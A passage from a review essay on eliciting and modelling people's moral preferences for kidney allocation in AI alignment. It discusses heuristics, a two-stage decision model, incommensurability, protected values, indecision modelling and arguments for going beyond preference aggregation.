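Students who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking reversed less often, and those who put more faith in their intuitions reversed more often. Both correlations were weak (−0.25 and 0.18), and an earlier experiment by the same research group on killing one person to save several had not found the correlation with analytic thinking.

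In a third experiment, 126 people rated the programmes either side by side or one at a time. People who saw them side by side rated the programme with better survival as more ethical. People who saw one at a time rated the two kinds of programme about the same. A survival rate is hard to judge without another to compare it with, but chest pain is easy to recognise as bad on its own. Lemli and Landy had therefore expected people who saw one programme at a time to favour symptom relief, but they did not.

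Many participants failed a check question in which one programme was better in both respects. Lemli and Landy excluded the 102 of 251 people who failed it in the first experiment, and about half failed in the third. The disease was also imaginary, and people probably answer more steadily about things they have thought about before. This offers designers only limited reassurance, because a kidney survey also asks members of the public about cases most of them have never considered.

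Designers who only ask people to choose will not see these reversals, but their weights still depend on having asked that way. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) suggests matching as an alternative for kidney surveys, since a participant who fills in the value that makes two patients equal shows exactly where her preference switches. If Lemli and Landy's results carry over to kidneys, though, matching would produce different weights from choosing, and designers could not tell from the data which set was hers.

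### Why people would use shortcuts

People who form their answers on the spot need a method for doing so. Lemli and Landy suspect that choosing and rating prompt people to go by whatever is easiest to judge, while matching forces them to calculate. A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the information, and psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators, have catalogued many. Someone who uses *tallying* counts how many features favour each option and ignores how much they favour it. Someone who uses a *threshold* checks only whether a number is high enough. Someone who goes by the *prominent feature* considers only the most important feature on which the options differ.

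Using a heuristic isn't necessarily a mistake. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that anyone with limited time and memory has to simplify moral problems somehow. In their theory, a person can keep track of more individuals and how they affect one another, or follow the consequences further into the future, but doing more of one leaves less capacity for the other. A committee member thinking about everyone on a waiting list may have to apply one crude rule to them all, while a doctor with a single patient can think about what will happen to the patient's children.

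Two people with the same values can therefore disagree because they simplified differently, and a survey would record this as a difference in values. However, Kanwal and colleagues offer no new data, and they measure what is lost by simplifying against an ideal calculation of moral value, which assumes there is one correct total to approximate.

### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults online between January and July 2024 to find out which shortcuts people use. They told each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was designing rules for allocating kidneys, and asked which facts about patients ought to count. Each participant then judged three pairs of patients and explained the decisions. The patients had six features: years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting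 list and past serious crimes. In the first pair, two features that the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because participants in an earlier survey had often changed their answers to them. The interviewees also split on these two pairs, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

Half the participants applied a threshold to a feature or otherwise weighed it nonlinearly. Three considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that a child's suffering at losing a parent is enormous whether there is one child or two, and that she could not see how to weigh one against the other. She had a moral reason for her threshold, so it would be unfair to call it a way of saving effort.

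Four participants took their thresholds for waiting time from the interview itself. The interviewers had explained at the start that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and these participants then treated waiting time as important only when it fell within that range. They can hardly have arrived with this rule. It seems a sensible use of what they had just learned, and it is also a clear case of people constructing a preference during the elicitation.

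When the features pointed in different directions, eight participants decided at least one case on a single feature. One of them, who called the decision really difficult, went with years of life gained "in a spot of indecisiveness". Another felt that everything else cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longest. Four participants gave each patient points, but one of them gave extra weight to dependents and years of life, so his method was close to a weighted sum. Some participants let one feature change how much another mattered. For example, two thought that dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

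Seven participants set aside differences they considered small, and this habit causes more trouble for rational-choice models than thresholds do. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a gap of five years or less, and take three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 15 | 1 |
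| Z | 10 | 2 |

X and Y are close in age, so she picks Y, who has a dependent. Y and Z are also close in age, so she picks Z, who has more dependents. But X and Z are ten years apart, so she picks X. Her choices form a cycle even though she applied her rule correctly each time. No set of utilities can reproduce them, whichever features the designer chooses. A participant could follow this rule for a long time without anyone noticing, because the cycle appears only if the survey includes all three pairs.

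Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they were explaining their view. One had dismissed working hours, then found himself using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed doubts about their decisions, and some wanted more information, which they said might change their answer. Changing one's mind for a reason seems quite different from answering differently because a survey left a number blank, and a designer might well want to keep only the first kind of change.

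The interviews also contain evidence for the conventional model. At the end of each interview, Keswani and colleagues described five ways of deciding and asked how well each matched the participant's own. Many thought the best match was giving the features weights and adding them up, and some said they had been trying to do this. When asked for the weights, they could say which features counted for more but not by how much.

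Twenty people judging three pairs each are too few to show how common any rule is. An interviewer who asks for reasons also tends to hear about rules that are easy to put into words, and people don't always know how they reach a decision. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused how they had decided with what they would recommend as policy. The interviews are better evidence that people believe they follow such rules than that the rules produced their choices. To test whether they did, researchers need a model that can find the rules in the choices themselves.

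### A model with two stages

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built one. In the first stage, an *editing rule* for each feature turns the raw value into a number. The rule might ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or let each extra unit count for less than the last. In the second stage, another rule combines the edited numbers into a decision. For two patients A and B, the basic version is

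P(A over B) = σ( [h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁)] + [h₂(a₂) − h₂(b₂)] + … )

where a₁ and b₁ are the patients' values on the first feature, h₁ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the total into a probability.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about how the probabilities of a person's choices hang together:

- *Complementarity*: it makes no difference which patient comes first.
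- *Weak transitivity*: the probability of choosing A over C follows, by some continuous formula, from the probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over C.
- *Codomain span*: for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another patient whom the first would beat with exactly that probability.
- *Noninteractive compositionality*: the effect of changing two features of a patient follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
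- *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the same holds except for a few designated features, which may alter how the others count.

The main theorem is that if complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span hold, every patient has a single score, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. The proof relies on the fact that probabilities that combine by a fixed formula can be converted into distances that add up, so that the distance from A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This places the patients on a line, and each patient's score is their position on it. If noninteractive compositionality also holds, the score is a sum of separate amounts, one for each feature, as in the formula above. The conditional version of that axiom lets the amount for one feature depend on another, so that dependents can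 count for more when the patient is young.

With two added assumptions, the model becomes *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The first is that σ is the logistic curve used in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the second is that every editing rule is linear, so each additional dependent adds the same amount. The result is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the utility, the usual choice in early systems. Cousins and colleagues think linearity is the assumption that needs defending. In their experiments, they require only that each editing rule never reverse direction, though it may stay level, which allows for thresholds.

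Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as much weaker than those of classical choice theory, and say that weak transitivity does not presuppose a single underlying utility function. But their theorem shows that weak transitivity implies one when combined with complementarity and codomain span. The two-stage model drops the weighted sum but keeps the ranking, so it cannot represent the participant who looked at dependents only when the years were close, or anyone whose answer depends on which patient is on the left. Cousins and colleagues accept that real people sometimes break these axioms, which they say describe how a person would ideally decide. They leave open whether an AI system should copy the ideal or the actual process.

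### One dependent or three

Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision-makers who follow rules like those from the interviews. The first, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life. It also gives each patient one point each for having any dependents and for having waited more than six years. The program then adds normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in points, and DM1 chooses patient A if the result is above zero.

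Suppose A would gain 12 years and has waited 2 years, while B would gain 8 years, has waited 7 years and has no dependents. We can compare DM1 with a linear model that has invented weights of 0.1 per year gained, 0.4 per dependent and 0.2 per year waited.

| A's dependents | DM1's points (A, B) | DM1: P(A over B) | Linear scores (A, B) | Linear model: P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0.84 | 2.8, 2.2 | 0.65 |
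| 1 | 2, 1 | 0.84 | 2.0, 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.6, 2.2 | 0.35 |

Going from three dependents to one makes no difference to DM1, but it switches the linear model's choice from A to B. Different weights would move the point where the model switches but wouldn't fix the problem, because DM1 makes a single jump between no dependents and some, and a straight line has to spread that jump evenly over each additional dependent. When Cousins and colleagues fitted the two-stage model to DM1's choices, it recovered both the jump for dependents and the one for waiting more than six years.

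Even the two-stage model can't copy DM1 exactly. DM1 gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years, so a lead of one year counts as much as a lead of twenty. But if each patient has a fixed score for years gained, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Another simulated decision-maker, DM5, compares patients this way on every feature and counts the wins. DM5 was also the only one of the five for whom the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and a small neural network, roughly as one would expect given this limitation.

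### Accuracy and trust

For real choices, Cousins and colleagues used the kidney surveys of Boerstler and colleagues, with 15 participants in Study One and 40 in Study Two. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70 per cent of her answers, and predicted the rest. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
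| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Bradley-Terry baseline | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Logistic regression did well using the same Bradley-Terry formula as the baseline that got 0.78, so that result doesn't show that the formula itself predicts poorly. Logistic regression computes each patient's score as a weighted sum, while the baseline used a neural network. The network is probably the cause of the weaker result, because it had only a few hundred answers per person to learn from. The decision tree predicted worse than the weighted sum, even though it consists entirely of if-then rules.

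On real people, the more faithful two-stage model was no more accurate in one study and one percentage point more accurate in the other, while accuracies typically varied between individuals by five or six points. The two-stage model can also match a logistic regression whenever that fits best, so it would be surprising if it did much worse. Such a small margin is hardly evidence that people use thresholds. It isn't evidence that they weigh and add either, because the surveys gave the models little chance to differ. In Study One, patients had zero, one or two dependents, and a straight line is never far from a threshold over such a short range. Noise also limits every model's accuracy. When DM1's scores differ by one point, even someone who knew the rule could predict the choice at most 84 per cent of the time.

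Similar average accuracy can hide differences between models. In the two-stage model of one Study One participant's choices, having one dependent rather than none mattered far more than having two rather than one, and years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns, yet its accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.78 for the two-stage model. Models with nearly equal accuracy can also be wrong about different patients. If one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 89, they could disagree on as many as 21 per cent of cases. A better experiment would ask participants about the cases where the models disagree. A good first case would be a choice between two patients who differ only in that one has three dependents and the other has one.

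Cousins and colleagues reply that they wanted more than accuracy. Predicting what people will pick may be enough for recommending films, they say, but decisions about kidneys have no correct answer to check a model against, so a person has to be able to see how the model decides and judge whether she accepts it. People also expect a machine that makes moral decisions to justify them much as a human would. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might prioritize something that she would not.

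This is a reasonable argument for preferring the two-stage model when accuracy is equal, but it depends on people understanding the fitted rules and trusting them more, which Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested. A participant might also accept a curve with a threshold as her own rule because it sounds sensible, even if she had decided in some other way.

Showing people the rules fitted to their answers would still be worthwhile, because they could say whether they used a threshold for a moral reason or just to finish the survey quickly.

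## The case that people hold several values with no single ranking

People who add up weighted features or follow a simple rule reach an answer in every case. Some philosophers doubt that every case has an answer, because people hold values that no common scale can measure exactly against each other. This *incommensurability* casts doubt on completeness, the assumption that people can rank any two options. The consistency tests described so far could hardly have detected incomplete preferences. In the war experiment, for instance, participants had to pick an option every time.

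Philosophers disagree about how much the word "incommensurable" covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some use it when options can be ranked but the distance between them can't be measured, as when someone knows that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but not by how much. Others, including Joseph Raz, use it only when the options can't be ranked at all. Either kind of incommensurability would be a problem for designers who average people's scores, and the second would be a problem even for those who only count votes.

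### Neither better, worse nor equal

The main argument that some options have no order is the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years of life from a kidney and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years and has one child. After thinking hard, a committee member cannot say that either ought to get the kidney ahead of the other. If she ranked them equally, the smallest improvement to either patient's prospects should decide it. Now suppose A would gain 20 years and one month, and call this case A+. She would certainly pick A+ over A, yet she still cannot say that A+ should come before B. So she did not rank A and B equally. In terms of utility, if u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) > u(A), then u(A+) > u(B), which she rejects.

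On Raz's view, options like these are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, thinks they are comparable, but that neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being *on a par*, and one of her examples is a career in accounting and a career in skydiving. She argues that such options are comparable through a chain of small steps. Applied to the kidney case, the chain starts with A gaining only a month. B clearly ought to come first then, so the two are comparable. A's gain then grows by a month at a time until it reaches 20 years. No single month seems enough to make a comparable pair incomparable, so A and B must still be comparable at the end. Arguments of this kind deserve some suspicion, since by similar reasoning no number of grains of sand makes a heap.

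A more modest explanation is that the committee member has a ranking but can't tell what it is, like someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher. One more month is too small a difference to help her. This explanation is difficult to rule out, and if it is correct, her preferences are complete.

Someone whose values are incommensurable can still rank some choices above others. Suppose her most exact view is that one dependent is worth between 5 and 15 years of life. A's lead of 10 years falls inside that range, as would a lead of 10 years and one month, so she doesn't rank A and B in either case. She would put A first if the lead were 20 years and B first if it were two. Economists can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers A to B only if A scores higher on all of them.

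A choice reveals a person's own trade-off only if she picked the option because she thought it better, and someone who has to answer may simply pick one. The usual objection is that people do choose, even between values they call incomparable. If the committee gives the kidney to A, it has treated ten years of life as worth at least as much as one dependent, and enough choices like that would determine an exchange rate. This is right about the finished system, because any rule that covers every case implies some trade-off, but it may be wrong about the members. If a committee member picks at random within her range, the fitted model will put her exchange rate near the middle, at about 10 years, and count her lack of a view as noise. If she always picks the same side, perhaps to be consistent with her first answer, the model will give her a precise rate that she would never have defended.

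Choices could still provide some evidence of incommensurability. Suppose a person, asked many times, picks A over B half the time, and picks A+ over A 95 per cent of the time because the extra month has no drawback. Bradley-Terry then predicts that she will also pick A+ over B 95 per cent of the time. If she does so only 51 per cent of the time, the formula is wrong. Her answers wouldn't prove incommensurability, though, because a random-utility model in which the noise affects A and A+ alike could also produce them.

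### Values people refuse to trade

Sometimes people refuse to weigh one thing against another. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, gave that name to values that people resist trading for other things, especially money. They proposed that the refusals come from rules about actions. Someone with a rule against destroying forests cares about not taking part in the destruction, as well as about how many trees are left. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, summarise early findings that people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would make no difference. These people also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Across three experiments in *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found that people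 with protected values had a stronger bias towards letting harm happen rather than causing it, so they may refuse to wipe out two species of fish to save twenty.

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react when somebody else proposes a forbidden trade. As Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues recount, Tetlock's group defined a *sacred value* as one that a community treats as infinitely important, which rules out even comparing it with ordinary goods. Offers of money for such values provoked moral outrage and *moral cleansing*, in which people try to reaffirm their own decency. In one of the group's studies, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between the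 lives of two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a *taboo trade-off* and the choice between two lives a *tragic* one. Kidney surveys mostly ask about tragic trade-offs, which may be why participants are willing to answer them. Participants might react very differently to a question that included the cost of each transplant.

A protected value also causes a technical problem. If a participant never lets any number of life-years outweigh one feature, that feature has no best-fitting weight, because a larger weight always fits her answers slightly better. The program stops at whatever limit its designer set, and that limit determines how much she influences an average. Baron and Leshner describe the same difficulty in surveys that ask what people would pay to save a forest, where one infinite answer makes the average infinite.

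Baron and Leshner tested how firm these refusals are in seven experiments. In one, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes from a manufacturer that uses child labour. They called an action unacceptable, no matter how great the benefits, 57 per cent of the time. An interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that might justify the actions they had ruled out. They could do this for about half of their protected values, but gave up only about one in ten. In another experiment, some people had to think of counterexamples for half of the items. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and barely changed on the rest.

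Lowering the risk made more difference. Forty-nine people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. Some had said that they would accept a given harm only if the chance of it happening was zero, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, these people still approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5 per cent of the time if it was one in ten. Someone who gave a value infinite importance would reject the wheat in both cases, although, as Baron and Leshner point out, people may treat a tiny probability as zero. In a further experiment, participants had to imagine cutting one of two government programmes that they had called protected. In 66 per cent of cases they did not think that either cut would be immoral.

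Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". "Weakly held" seems overstated, since about nine in ten of the students' refusals survived a direct challenge, and some students who gave way may have been obliging the interviewer. A refusal that gives way at one in ten million may also hold in every case a hospital will ever face, and the designer would then have to treat it as absolute.

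*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) reports that people with strong protected values were more consistent in one respect. Changing how a problem was worded did not sway them, though it did sway people with few such values. The indifference to numbers is less well established, because *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reproduced it with one way of assessing preferences but not with another.

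### Several rankings in one person

People can also hold conflicting values without refusing to trade any of them. Flanigan and Si (2026) model such a person mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, she ultimately judges *decision rules*, each of which specifies what to do in every possible case, such as who gets the kidney for every possible pair of patients. She has several *priorities*, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each priority is a complete and transitive ranking of all the decision rules, as rational-choice theory requires. One priority might rank rules by how many years of life they save, and another by how many children keep a parent. The person as a whole, however, need not have a single ranking.

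When she has to choose between patients A and B, she considers how much better the rule would be, according to each priority, if it picked A here. Call this amount d, which is negative if picking B would be better. She multiplies each d by the weight w of its priority and keeps separate totals for the two sides:

evidence for A = the sum of w × d over priorities with d above 0

evidence for B = the sum of w × |d| over priorities with d below 0

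Two thresholds then determine her state of mind. If the sum of the two totals is below the first threshold, she is indifferent. If the sum is large enough but the difference between the totals is too small a share of it, she is in conflict. Otherwise she prefers the patient with more evidence.

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which only the evidence for A minus the evidence for B matters. This difference is the sum of w × d over all the priorities. If each priority judges every case separately, d is A's value on that priority minus B's, so the sum is u(A) − u(B), where u is the weighted total of a patient's values. With both thresholds at zero, she is never indifferent or in conflict. Converting the difference into a probability with the logistic curve then gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Flanigan and Si also prove the converse, that anyone who follows Bradley-Terry fits their model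 with a single priority.

An example shows what gets lost. Suppose that the reasons for A and for B have the strengths below, and that the person is indifferent if they add up to less than 0.5 and in conflict if the difference is less than a quarter of the total. (Flanigan and Si keep the evidence for each side between 0 and 1, but larger numbers are easier to read.)

| Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Total | Difference | Bradley-Terry: P(A over B) | State of mind |
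|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | Conflict |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Indifference |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.73 | Conflict |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | Prefers A |

Suppose a person is choosing between patients A and B. If A's longer life counts for +5 and B's child counts for −5, the score difference is zero. It is also zero if the patients are alike in every way that matters to her. Bradley-Terry predicts a 50 per cent chance of choosing either patient in both cases, though she might agonise over the first decision and not care which patient she chooses in the second.

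The model also reproduces the committee member's reaction to the extra month. Suppose the month adds 0.6 to the reasons for A. If each side already has reasons of strength 5, the difference is only 6 per cent of the total, and she remains in conflict. If neither side has any reasons, 0.6 is enough for her to prefer A. A designer could test for such conflict by adding a small advantage to one patient and checking whether an undecided person makes up her mind.

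Raz would probably not accept this as a model of incommensurability, because a person who scores the reasons for A and the reasons for B at 5 each must already have put years of life and dependents on a common scale. Flanigan and Si describe a person who can weigh her values roughly but doesn't treat a small difference as decisive. That is a more modest claim than Raz's, and probably a more plausible one about most people.

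### Priorities that single comparisons hide

The derivation of Bradley-Terry assumed that each priority can be applied to each case separately, but many moral priorities can't. Someone who thinks that no part of a city should get far fewer kidneys than another can't use that priority to choose between two patients without knowing who gets the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si call such a priority *inseparable*. Another example is equal treatment, which requires a rule to give the same decision in two cases that differ only in, say, a patient's race.

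In a version of one of their examples, two kidneys are available, and for each one a patient from the north of the city competes with an equally suitable patient from the south. A participant from the north gives a weight of 0.9 to an even split and 0.1 to helping her own district.

| Decision rule | Even split | Own district | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys to the north | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
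| One to each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both kidneys to the south | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She takes a survey on who should get the first kidney. Fairness favors the northern patient if the other kidney goes south, and favors the southern patient equally strongly if it goes north. She isn't told where it goes, and if she averages over the two possibilities, these reasons cancel. That leaves only her slight loyalty to the north, so she leans toward the northern patient, and does so again when asked about the other kidney. With enough answers, a program can fit her choices perfectly with a rule that sends both kidneys north. By her own standards, that rule scores 0.10 when 0.95 was possible. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly, as fairness does here, no analysis of such comparisons can recover its weight.

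A priority that only partly cancels out can mislead designers in a different way. Suppose another participant wants 55 per cent of kidneys to go to the north, because more patients live there, and judges a rule by the sum of the squared gaps between each district's share and its target. Giving this kidney to the north reduces that sum by 0.60 if the other goes to the south, while giving it to the south reduces the sum by 0.40 if the other goes to the north. On average she favours the north for each kidney, so the fitted rule gives the north 100 per cent.

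These results depend on how people fill in what the question leaves out. Flanigan and Si's general proof covers averaging and any other method that treats all the possible decisions elsewhere alike. But a real participant may picture the hospital as it is now and favour whichever district has been losing out. Or she may try to be fair within the survey, and pick a southern patient because she picked a northern one last time. A program that assumes her answers are independent would treat that choice as noise, even though she is following her main priority.

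Freedman and colleagues' survey has the same problem. Its 28 comparisons could not have shown whether participants would accept the resulting gap in match rates between the most and least favoured patients. A designer could find out by showing people the overall results of several rules and asking which is best. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first, then using the comparisons only to estimate the weight of each priority. They have not yet tried this with real participants, and it would depend on translating a phrase like "fair to both districts" into a formula that the person would agree matches what she meant.

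### Letting people answer "undecided"

There is reasonable evidence that people feel undecided when they answer kidney surveys. Flanigan and Si searched the 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign. One of them, choosing between 20 years for a patient without dependents and 10 years for a patient with one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si also counted hedging and self-correction, which are common in unscripted speech, so 18 out of 20 is probably an overestimate.

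*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people don't have to choose. Two groups answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". The table counts votes for the more popular patient in each question.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
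|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If the coin-flippers had no leaning, splitting their votes equally should reproduce the result of the group that had to choose. That group gave the more popular patient 83 per cent, but splitting the votes gives 77 per cent, and leaving the coin flips out gives 89 per cent. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, the undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time if people had been made to choose. Many undecided people therefore lean towards one patient but do not want to act on that leaning.

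McElfresh and colleagues describe a case in which participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. A model fitted to the forced choices would show a strong preference for lighter drinkers, and a system that used it to allocate kidneys would turn down the heavier drinker every time.

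In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues compared five explanations of indecision. Each is a formula that scores the three possible answers (A, B and the coin) and converts the scores into probabilities. One explanation is that people are undecided when two patients are close. In its formula, the score for A is u(A) − u(B), the score for B is the reverse, and the coin has a fixed score. With a fixed score of 1, someone facing two equally good patients flips the coin 58 per cent of the time. If A leads by two points, this falls to 27 per cent. The researchers fitted every formula to 20 answers from each of 106 people who had flipped the coin at least once, and tested it on another 20.

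| The person is undecided when | Number of people it fitted best |
|---|---|
| the patients' scores are close | 29 |
| both patients score high | 22 |
| the patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| both patients score low | 8 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network fitted 30 people best, and a standard model or random answering fitted the other six best. The explanation closest to strict incommensurability, on which any conflict between features leaves a person undecided, was not the best fit for anyone, so people evidently do trade features off. The two most successful explanations were close scores and two strong candidates. Flanigan and Si describe their own idea of conflict as a mixture of these two, which is mildly encouraging for their model. But the margins were small. For the median person, the close-scores formula gave the actual answers a typical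 probability of about 43 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the standard model and 33 per cent for random answering. Twenty answers are also too few to say with any confidence why a particular person flipped the coin.

It is also hard to predict when people will be undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used the same data to train four open language models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested them on each person's next 10. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent for people who had to choose, and from 45 to 66 per cent for people who could flip a coin. But the trained models missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which a person was undecided, and when they did predict indecision, the person had usually made up her mind. One likely reason is that the models were given the patients' details but not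 who was answering, so they could not learn that different people are undecided about different cases.

Without such training, language models hardly ever chose the coin. Dickerson and colleagues also offered them other ways to abstain, including "I need more information", but this had little effect. The models they tested were from 2024 and 2025 and have since been superseded. A designer who used models like these in place of human participants would therefore lose most of the indecision that people show.

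Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the harm from forcing people to answer and the benefit of an "undecided" option. The simulated participants had known weights on five features, and a program chose questions and tried to recover the weights. When undecided participants had to choose, they flipped a coin, went by their most important feature, or picked the patient most like themselves. The program assumed Bradley-Terry, and its estimates of the weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the value at stake, but in the worst cases they lost between 17 and 39 per cent.

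Recording indecision made the estimated weights much more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. When a program discarded undecided answers, the error was still 0.34 after 100 questions. Even when the simulated people followed Bradley-Terry perfectly and always chose, the error after 100 questions was 0.16. Recording indecision helps because "undecided" can be a precise answer. If someone is torn between ten years of life and one dependent, her weights must make the two roughly equal, whereas picking one option shows only that it probably scores higher.

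Real surveys are unlikely to gain as much. The simulated participants reported conflict with some noise but were never wrong about being indifferent, so each report of indifference ruled out some weights with certainty. Real people may also answer "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge.

Letting participants say why they were undecided made almost no difference in the simulations, but the reason can matter a great deal when a hospital combines their answers. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a vote in which X beats Y by 10 to 6 when everyone has to choose. When people can abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. If those seven are indifferent, the hospital can reasonably let the others decide and pick Y. If they are torn, the hospital has reason to ask someone to review the case before the system settles it by one vote.

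## The case that moral views rest on reasons, norms and agreements

Someone who cannot decide between two patients can usually still give reasons for choosing either one. One might live longer, for example, while the other is raising a small child alone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people build their preferences from such reasons, and that a record of choices leaves them out. A designer with only that record knows which patient a participant chose, but not what the participant valued in that patient or why.

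### From reasons to a choice

In rational-choice theory, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Philosophers call such a concept *thin*. A *thick* concept, such as honest, helpful or healthy, both describes and evaluates something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people rely on thick concepts when they make decisions, and that applying one can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

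The proposed model has three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. Suppose a committee member is choosing between patient A, who would gain 20 years of life, and patient B, who would gain 10 and has a child to look after. She first judges the patients separately under each concept she thinks relevant, so A might rank higher on benefit and B on care for the vulnerable. She then tries to combine these judgments in a way that suits the occasion. She might weigh them against each other, give one strict priority, or require a minimum of one before considering the other. If she fails to combine them, the patients remain unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has.

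The usual model is a special case of this one, because the middle stage can produce a weighted sum. Unlike that model, it keeps the separate judgments and lets people combine them differently in different settings. This flexibility also makes it hard to test, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose it without fitting it to anyone's choices. They accept that people skip the stages when a decision has become a habit. They also mention psychologists who think that reasons usually justify what people do rather than cause it. If those psychologists are right, a person's stated reasons could show what she would accept as a justification without reliably predicting her next choice.

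### Claims about people and claims about machines

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people depart from utility maximization in systematic ways because their time and memory are limited, that some of their preferences are incomplete, and that preferences derive from values. They also make the normative claims that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility, that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

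Whether preferences derive from reasons is a separate question from whether decisions should follow combined preferences. Someone who agrees that preferences derive from reasons might still want a hospital to count preferences, much as an election counts votes without asking voters for their reasons. Someone else might believe that every participant has a perfect utility function and still deny that the hospital should follow the average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, adding up their answers may measure enjoyment well enough, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot ought to generate the stories. They suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

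They also reinterpret the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Raters typically judge how well an answer meets some standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. On this reading, they are more like examiners working from a marking scheme, although developers call the results human preferences. A survey that asks who *should* get a kidney may be similar. Two participants who disagree might then have applied the same standard differently or applied different standards, and a designer could not tell which from their fitted weights.

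Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept utility functions for narrow decisions that involve no sharp practical or moral dilemmas. People readily trade quality against cost when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they plan a trip, and a single score does little harm there. Deciding who receives a kidney would hardly count as a decision of this kind.

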